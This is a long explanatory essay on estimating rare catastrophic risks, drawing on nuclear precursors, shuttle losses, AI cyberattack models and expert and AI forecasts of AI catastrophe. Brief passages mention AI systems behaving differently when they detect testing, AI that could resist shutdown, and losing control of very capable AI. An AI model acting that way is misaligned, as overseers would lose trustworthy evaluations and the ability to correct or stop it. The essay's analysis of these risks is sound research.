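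In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count five damaged reactors, while Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents. The counts differ because one tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The reactor count gives a higher rate, about 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year. Both counts are correct, but a planner who used the higher rate and treated reactors as independent would expect too many accidents and too few with several meltdowns at once.

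### Learning from near misses

A precursor is an event that would have led to the catastrophe if something else had also gone wrong. For example, the 2011 tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded a neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived and the operators prevented core damage. Precursors are much more common than meltdowns, so they can reveal a change in risk much sooner.

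For each precursor, analysts use an event tree to estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage. They add up these chances and divide by the reactor-years of operation. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce twenty precursors with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage and two with a 1 in 100 chance. The sum is 0.04, so the estimated rate is 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged.

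Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC used precursors to estimate a rate of 2.3 in 1,000 for American reactors from 1969 to 1979, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. Their own analysis shows a fall of about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to the changes the NRC then required. The size of the fall is uncertain. The NRC gave the Three Mile Island accident a probability of 1, although the valve that stuck open might have closed, and this inflates the estimate for the 1970s. Even so, nobody could have detected an improvement from meltdowns alone, since the United States had only one.

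Analysts can also use precursors to find pathways that their models lack. Of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010, 30% were events that the NRC's models did not capture. Analysts can then add these pathways before one causes an accident. But they use a similar model to assign a chance to each precursor, so the method may still understate the risk of rare disasters that exceed what a plant was designed to withstand.

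### The space shuttle

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th flight in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Most of the estimates below come from Benjamin and colleagues, but the one from just after the Challenger accident comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
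| 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| Just after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| 1995, covering part of the shuttle | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010, covering the whole shuttle | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses | 1 in 68 |

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 10,000 per flight, according to the Los Angeles Times. If that had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 11,000. The 1983 estimate was much closer to the actual loss rate, which suggests that NASA would have done better to rely on even a rough base rate from other rockets than on its engineers' confidence. The estimates made after 2003 fit the record well, but by then the analysts knew about both losses.

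Engineers knew before either accident that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, as they did on Challenger, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, as it did on Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues blame the underestimates of these risks on confidence from earlier successes and on poorly tested damage models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA had also chosen to rank failures mainly by how severe their consequences would be and seldom calculated how likely they were.

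The shuttle's early successes justified little confidence in its safety. Using what they learned from both accidents, analysts later put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, and Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. At a risk of 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 12%. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights rule out only a risk above 1 in 8, at 95% confidence.

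The risk did not fall steadily with experience either. Design changes after Challenger cut it by about 40%. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, which caused more debris to hit the orbiter. After Columbia, the risk fell by about 35%.

Benjamin and colleagues use such records to estimate the ratio of a new system's total early risk to the risk from known and properly understood causes. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed in a hurry, 5 for the shuttle at the time of Challenger, and 3 for the American Atlas rocket. It was about 1 for the Delta rocket, whose designers started from an older rocket and replaced its unreliable parts. These ratios are rough, since nobody had done a full risk assessment for the early rockets. But they give a planner some basis for setting a safety margin, and for making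 it larger when technology is new and rushed. The margin serves a similar purpose to the correction that Ord and colleagues proposed for flawed arguments.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattack

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, mostly to cyberattacks, where data are least scarce. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), split an attack on a large company into six steps and asked experts to estimate the chance of success at one of them. A team led by SaferAI then built nine complete scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. The team calculates the expected yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attacking groups, the attacks per group, the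 chance of success and the damage per success.

The first step was to estimate the damage without AI. In the scenario for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) used against small and medium-sized businesses, ten groups each launch 200 attacks a year. About 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack, such as 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for completing the final encryption.

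As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom payments in this scenario to the roughly 3,000 people they think may be in the trade. They got $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. This supports the estimate without AI but doesn't test the estimate of how much AI adds.

To estimate that, they asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. For the ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts each gave about 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them, and revised them. This took so long that Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the role of five experts for the other eight scenarios. A computer then drew values at random from the ranges, many thousands of times, to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

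With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage was even higher with AI that could solve every task in the two tests. AI has improved so much since then that this second set of results probably describes the present better. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the 2025 AI appeared to reduce expected damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so part of the reduction comes from the method.

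The size of the increases is much less certain than their direction. In the ransomware scenario, which both human experts and the AI model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the model's. The scenarios also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI they use, and they leave out improvements in defence. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help to set priorities.

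### Thresholds and hazard lists

AI companies publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, usually in words such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to put numbers on such thresholds. Its inputs would include test results, experts' attempts to misuse the AI, reports of real attacks, and expert opinion. Just as a gamma prior works like an earlier record, each expert estimate would count as a certain number of imaginary observations, so real data would gradually outweigh it.

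The output would be a probability for each risk level, such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". An analyst could then change one input at a time to see which capability or defence matters most. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing, identifying variables such as the volume of AI-enabled attacks, but does not propose a definitive threshold. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide how much risk is intolerable, since a network cannot determine this.

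*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) focuses on finding the pathways to harm. Assessors go through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how both competence and incompetence in each area could cause harm. They trace pathways forward from the system and backward from the harm, then put each risk in a band and record their assumptions in a workbook. This systematic search should reduce the number of omitted pathways. The bands avoid false precision, but a planner who wants an expected loss still has to choose a number within each band.

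### What 22 experts found missing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such models still need. They were dissatisfied with every source of data. Tests show that an AI system has a capability, but not how often people would use it to do harm. Developers can tune a system to do well on a test, and the system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Records of real attacks seldom show whether AI played a part. Murray and colleagues needed data on attacks made without AI for their starting estimates, and such attacks will become harder to find as AI spreads. Experts who understand both AI and the hazard are scarce.

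Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. This is the same mistake as multiplying the averages for skilled and unskilled groups. Correcting it takes a lot of work, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten inputs has 45. Some participants therefore doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate. Murray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking about each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded.

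Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes. The participants suggested testing parts of the model instead, for example by measuring how much better novices do at a hacking task with AI and comparing the result with the model's estimate. Analysts can also check whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the inputs. This test is weaker because a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Most participants wanted analysts to update their models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates.

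Any set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds. That makes them more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a system is safe. But a partial list gives a lower bound only if the estimates for its pathways are not too high. This is far from certain, since the two sets of estimates in Murray and colleagues' ransomware figures differ so much.

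### Failure modes that nobody has listed

The most serious objection to all these models is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI. Analysts missed important pathways to accidents even in reactors, which have a fixed purpose and a known set of parts. A general-purpose AI system can do many things its developers never planned, for users they don't know, and its abilities change with each version. Murray and colleagues concede that their method cannot handle a completely new kind of attack.

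They reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is impossible if one calls a risk "high" and another "moderate". An explicit model can also show which assumption is driving the result. For example, Murray and colleagues could trace part of the apparent fall in espionage damage to the simulated experts' narrow ranges. A verbal judgment that AI does not help spies would have been much harder to correct. But when they looked for the main source of uncertainty in their totals, all four factors contributed about equally, so better data on any one would not resolve the uncertainty.

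This reply supports writing the model down, but it doesn't make the total complete. A planner can add a margin for what is missing, though the ratios from rockets and reactors are only a loose guide to how large it should be for AI. She can also favour safeguards that work on many pathways. In the pandemic example, halving the chance that attackers get past the AI's safeguards cuts the total risk by about 35%, because it doesn't reduce the risk from accidents. Halving the chance that an outbreak escapes control halves the risk from both attacks and accidents, and it would also help against outbreaks that start in ways she hasn't imagined.

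## Asking forecasters: experts, superforecasters and AI models

When analysts lack data for some of a causal model's inputs, they have to ask people for estimates, as Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts. A planner can also skip the model and ask forecasters for the probability of the catastrophe itself. Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe were produced this way.

### Turning many opinions into one number

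In an elicitation, participants usually start by working alone, each giving an estimate with reasons, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. They then read and discuss one another's answers and revise their own. This removes disagreements that arose only because people understood the question differently. The organisers then combine the revised estimates. Researchers call the process the Delphi method when the answers stay anonymous and go through several rounds.

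The method used to combine forecasts can greatly change the estimate for a rare event. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which is also commonly used, gives 0.7%. A planner who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it is then the total probability of the disaster. But the mean depends mostly on the 20% forecast. If that forecast had been 40%, the mean would have risen to 9.2% and the median would have stayed at 1%.

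Weighting all forecasts equally wastes information if some participants are better forecasters than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests them on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that someone with accurate ranges would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose one expert's ranges contain nine of ten true answers and another's contain four. Accurate ranges would contain four or fewer about once in 7,000 times, so the second expert gets almost no weight. The full calculation also checks how the answers fall around the medians. An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges.

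Seed questions need to resemble the question being forecast. An engineer's accuracy in predicting valve failures is some guide to her accuracy in predicting pump failures. For an AI catastrophe, the organisers have to ask about smaller events in the nearer future, and skill at predicting those may not carry over.

Similar steps help when the forecaster is an AI model. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that a single model's answers were unstable from run to run, and that a simple average of many runs was hard to beat. A second model that read all the forecasts and chose a final number did worse than the average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when it looked for disagreements among the forecasts and searched for facts that might resolve them.

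### Why tiny probabilities are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 500 independent events whose true chance is 1%. Her forecasts imply an average of 0.5 events, but about five happen. If she were right, the chance of five or more would be only about 1 in 6,000, so counting the events is enough to show that her forecasts were too low.

The mistake has little effect on her score under the most common rule, the Brier score. The Brier score for a question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

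| Rule | Expected score per question, forecasting 1% | Expected score per question, forecasting 0.1% | Chance that 0.1% scores better over 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 12% |
| Logarithmic | 0.0560 | 0.0701 | 4% |

The Brier score penalizes this tenfold underestimate less than it would penalize a forecast of 51% for a fair coin. If she also answers ordinary questions, small differences in her scores on those will hide it. Under the logarithmic score, the underestimate gets a result 25% worse than the correct forecast. But one surprise can dominate a forecaster's whole record under this score, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

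Nobody has 500 independent questions about catastrophes. If each event had a one in 10,000 chance of happening, a forecaster would need to answer 50,000 questions before we could expect five events. Questions about AI disasters in different countries or years also depend largely on the same facts, so hundreds of them might provide only as much evidence as a few independent questions.

### Early forecasts of AI catastrophe

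The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. One study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

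Participants worked alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Since nobody could check the long-run answers in time, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages careful thought, but it rewards accuracy only if the other participants are accurate.

In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity, the superforecasters' median was 2.13%. The wording of such questions can greatly change the answers. According to the tournament's report, the general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers presented the question differently.

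In 2023 the institute tested whether a long discussion would bring the two sides together. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

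Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. One of the most promising was whether testers would find AI systems that could operate on their own and resist being shut down, but the organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the skeptics gave 30%.

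Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the argument. A safe century would be 99.88% likely if the skeptics were right and 80% likely if the concerned group were right, so it would favour the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1.

### The forecasts of 2026

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, and three newer sets of forecasts appeared in 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi survey in late 2025. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise and divided 100% probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

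On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability of these risks, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the combined chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk if the categories overlapped completely.

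The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted in May and June 2026. The panel's experts forecast the probability of AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They gave conditional forecasts, each assuming a particular pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median forecast was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030.

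In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began asking AI models for forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. Every week, each model does its own web research and gives probabilities with reasons (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). At launch, the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

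| Forecasters | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Kills at least 10% of people | 0.01% | | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 0.0001% | | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | | | 3% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | | | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | | | 20% |
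| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm; highest of 24 risks | 21.5% | | |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Kills over 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | Same | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | Same | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | Kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

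(The Delphi figure is a mean and the others are medians.)

### How far the definitions explain the gaps

The Delphi experts' 21.5% is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for the same year. Different definitions could explain much of this gap. Ten percent of humanity is about 820 million people, or 820 times the Delphi threshold for deaths. If AI disasters had the same heavy tail as the wars that Clauset studied, an event 820 times as large would be about 35 times less likely. With the tail of the epidemics that Marani and colleagues studied, it would be about 120 times less likely. Dividing 21.5% by those figures gives 0.6% and 0.2%, close to the LEAP and AIRO forecasts.

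This match is partly luck. The 21.5% covers only one of the 24 risks, and it includes catastrophes that cost $100 billion without killing a million people. There is also no strong reason to expect AI disasters to have the same tail as wars or epidemics.

The answers to another LEAP question show a disagreement that is harder to explain by definitions. The panel forecast the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 16% and 18% by 2031. This event should be more likely than the one in the Delphi study, because the threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower and the financial threshold is the same. Yet the Delphi experts gave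 a single category of risk a higher probability than either of these.

The Delphi estimates may be higher partly because the experts' scale included political harm, which the LEAP question left out. Some experts may also have added up losses over five years instead of imagining one event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that level would pass $100 billion, though AI plays a part in only some of these crimes. Using means instead of medians probably raised the Delphi figures too.

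The choice of experts is another likely cause. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

Forecasts of the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 rise from 2.13% among superforecasters in 2022 to 5% among LEAP experts and 12.3% among AI models in 2026. Different definitions explain little of this gap. Both the forecasters and the state of AI changed between the forecasts, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

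Planners can work out yearly rates from the chance of surviving each period. For 2031–2050, the AIRO forecasts imply a 94.4% chance of survival (0.94/0.9953), or a rate of about 0.29% a year.

| Period | AIRO models, yearly rate | LEAP experts, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% |

The AI models' forecasts imply a risk that rises and later falls, while the experts' forecasts imply a nearly constant rate. These rates are rough, since the medians for different years may come from different forecasters. The forecasts can also change quickly. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives AIRO's forecast for 2050 as less than 5%, compared with 6% at launch, and the difference may reflect one of the weekly updates.

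### Track records on AI progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

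This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, but the LEAP figures suggest that the increase should be limited. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. If she thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, her overall forecast is 2%, the same as the median LEAP expert's. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 75% only doubles her forecast to 4%. Even if rapid progress were certain, the forecast by 2100 would be 10%, half of the concerned group's 2023 forecast for the more extreme outcome of an existential catastrophe. Most of that disagreement must therefore be about what very capable AI would do, and a record of predicting AI progress doesn't test that.

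### Track records of AI forecasters

AI models have also become good forecasters in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems' scores on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. Some of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

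Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It notes that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they do better in teams. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026) found that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median and the AI systems, had reliably beaten the market prices that came with the questions.

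The objections have mattered less since September, when an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth. They competed against people forecasting at the same time, so an outdated human baseline cannot explain the result.

It is less clear how much AI models' forecasting skill helps with catastrophes. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the great advantage of AI forecasters is speed, since they can do a person's week of research in half an hour. This lets them support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates, but an unprecedented catastrophe has none. AIRO's models may instead find published human forecasts on the web and follow them. The four models at launch also came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement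 among four independent forecasters.

AI models' forecasts also tend to be too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that models often give about 60% when 85% would be more accurate, and corrected this by moving forecasts away from 50%. Doubling the logarithm of the odds, for example, turns 60% into 69%, but it also turns 1% into 0.01%. Planners should therefore be wary of applying a correction that works on everyday questions to forecasts of catastrophe. Without any correction, though, AI models' forecasts of rare disasters may be too high.

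Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable AI models can make worse forecasts when growth speeds up and then reverses. They tested about 30 models on series that grow faster and faster and may then turn, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. Each model gave a range of figures, including a high one that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. In simulated epidemics that an intervention cut short, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, but it was +0.61 when growth before the fall was linear. The more capable models were better at detecting exponential growth, and they raised their high figures to follow it.

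The same thing happened with 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead. The researchers used every season with enough data, rather than picking ones in which they knew the trend would reverse. Recognising that a trend might end did not always improve the forecast either. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the hyperinflation might stabilise, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

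The Brier score can hide this weakness because it tests only one threshold at a time. Suppose two models both give a 20% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and 1,000 people fall ill. Their Brier scores for that question are equal, even if one model's high figure was 10,000 and the other's was 100,000. Merrill and colleagues also used the pinball loss, which is 10% of the gap between the high figure and the outcome when the high figure is above the outcome. The two models' losses would then be 900 and 9,900. ForecastBench relied on yes-or-no questions, so it could not reveal the problem, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

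If AIRO's models share this weakness, they may assume too readily that AI capabilities will keep growing fast, and so overestimate the risk. AIRO's models are more capable than those in the study, which could make the weakness worse, but nobody has shown that it keeps growing with capability. However, during the 18 months that Todd reviewed, people who expected AI progress to slow down made a larger mistake than those who expected the trend to continue.

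### Whether the numbers should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), two computer scientists, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026. They don't object to forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises LEAP. But they think policy based on these estimates would lack legitimacy, because a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine, and a probability alone is not such a reason. They argue that a forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgment, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

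Estimating a risk from past cases requires a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no class is perfect. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. But they think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right for extinction, since without past cases an estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. It is less true of smaller disasters, because an AI-driven event that kills 50 people would have much in common with past industrial accidents and cyberattacks. The median forecasts of LEAP's experts and superforecasters both put the chance of at least one event of that size or cost by 2050 above 50%.

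Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Their example is a huge asteroid impact, whose probability scientists can estimate from physics and the record of smaller impacts. No comparable theory predicts whether a very capable AI would escape human control. The risk of deliberate misuse is easier to estimate because analysts can divide an attack into steps and test some of them, though they may still miss a way to carry one out.

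That leaves personal judgment, but forecasters have no record on extinction that anyone can check. They could instead be scored on smaller harms. AIRO also covers events that cause far fewer deaths, and Harford, who doubts that exchanging probabilities of doom is useful, grants that we might learn something about larger losses from observable ones. We learn less as the difference in size grows. A catastrophe that kills 820 million people is 820,000 times as large as an event that kills a thousand. If the number of events falls with size as a power law, the catastrophe is about 900 times rarer with an exponent of 0.5 and 820,000 times rarer with an exponent of 1. A forecaster with a perfect record on the smaller events could therefore still be wrong about the catastrophe by a factor of about 900.

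Conditional forecasts provide another partial check. The report on the 2023 project describes a person who gives a 25% chance of existential catastrophe. She gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% is 25%. By 2030 others can check whether she changed her forecast as she said she would and whether the event was about as likely as she thought, but they can't check whether the 6.2% or the 29.7% is correct.

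Forecasts that link AI's abilities to a smaller harm come closer to being testable. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities. But only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to find out whether AI forecasters are as good at conditional questions as at ordinary ones.

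*Tetlock Among the Machines* offers a different reply, pointing out that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and a programme costing $1 billion a year would cut its yearly probability by 1% in relative terms. The programme is worth its cost if that probability is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the programme is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%.

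Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with aliens also relies on an implicit forecast. They note that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. That is sensible because an invasion seems very unlikely, but no reference class or validated model supports this judgment either. They could answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. This principle is reasonable for a ban with large downsides, but it gives little guidance about a monitoring programme that restricts nobody.

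Their argument is therefore strong against using one forecast to justify a policy, but weaker against using forecasts at all. A planner can compare the range of forecasts with the probability at which her decision would change. If the $1 billion programme cost $100 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01% a year, and the rates from both LEAP's experts and AIRO's models are well above that. If it cost $10 billion, the probability would have to exceed 1% a year, and both sets of rates are well below that. At $1 billion, the programme is worthwhile at the AI models' rates but falls just short at the experts' rates, so she can't decide from the forecasts alone.

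## Choosing an action without agreed probabilities

When forecasts fall on both sides of a break-even probability, as they did for the $1 billion programme, a planner needs another way to choose. Decision theorists have proposed many rules for this situation, and a small example shows how much the resulting choices can differ.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 million, and experts put its yearly chance at 0.01%, 1% or 10%. The planner can do nothing, pay $2 million a year for a partial safeguard that halves the chance, or pay $25 million a year for a full safeguard that cuts it by 90%. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost with the partial safeguard is $2 million + 0.5% × $1,000 million, or $7 million a year.

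| Action (costs in $ million a year) | If the chance is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% | Largest regret | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 65 | 1.99 |
| Partial safeguard | 2.05 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 3.00 |
| Full safeguard | 25.01 | 26 | 35 | 24.91 | 25.20 |

If she minimises the worst expected cost, she buys the full safeguard, because its worst is 35, compared with 52 for the partial safeguard and 100 for doing nothing. If she minimises regret, she compares each action's cost with that of the best action for the same chance. The partial safeguard's largest regret is 17, the amount by which it costs more than the full one at 10%. The other two actions have larger maximum regrets, so she buys the partial safeguard. The last column averages the costs using weights of 90%, 9% and 1% for the three chances, and on that average she should do nothing.

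### Break-even chances

Before choosing a rule, the planner should work out how precisely she needs to know the yearly chance, p. The expected cost is 1,000p for doing nothing, 2 + 500p for the partial safeguard and 25 + 100p for the full one. Doing nothing has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.4%, the partial safeguard when p is between 0.4% and 5.75%, and the full safeguard when p is above 5.75%.

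She therefore only needs to know where p lies relative to these two values. Experts who put the chance at 0.5% and 5% disagree tenfold, but they can agree to buy the partial safeguard. Mistakes close to a break-even chance also add little cost. If the true chance is 0.3%, buying the partial safeguard costs 3.5 instead of 3.

The break-even chances depend on the other inputs. If the partial safeguard cuts the risk by only a quarter, it is worth buying only when the chance is above 0.8%. If the disaster would cost ten times as much, both original break-even chances fall to a tenth. But a planner can often test a safeguard or get a price quote for it, which is easier than estimating the frequency of something that has never happened.

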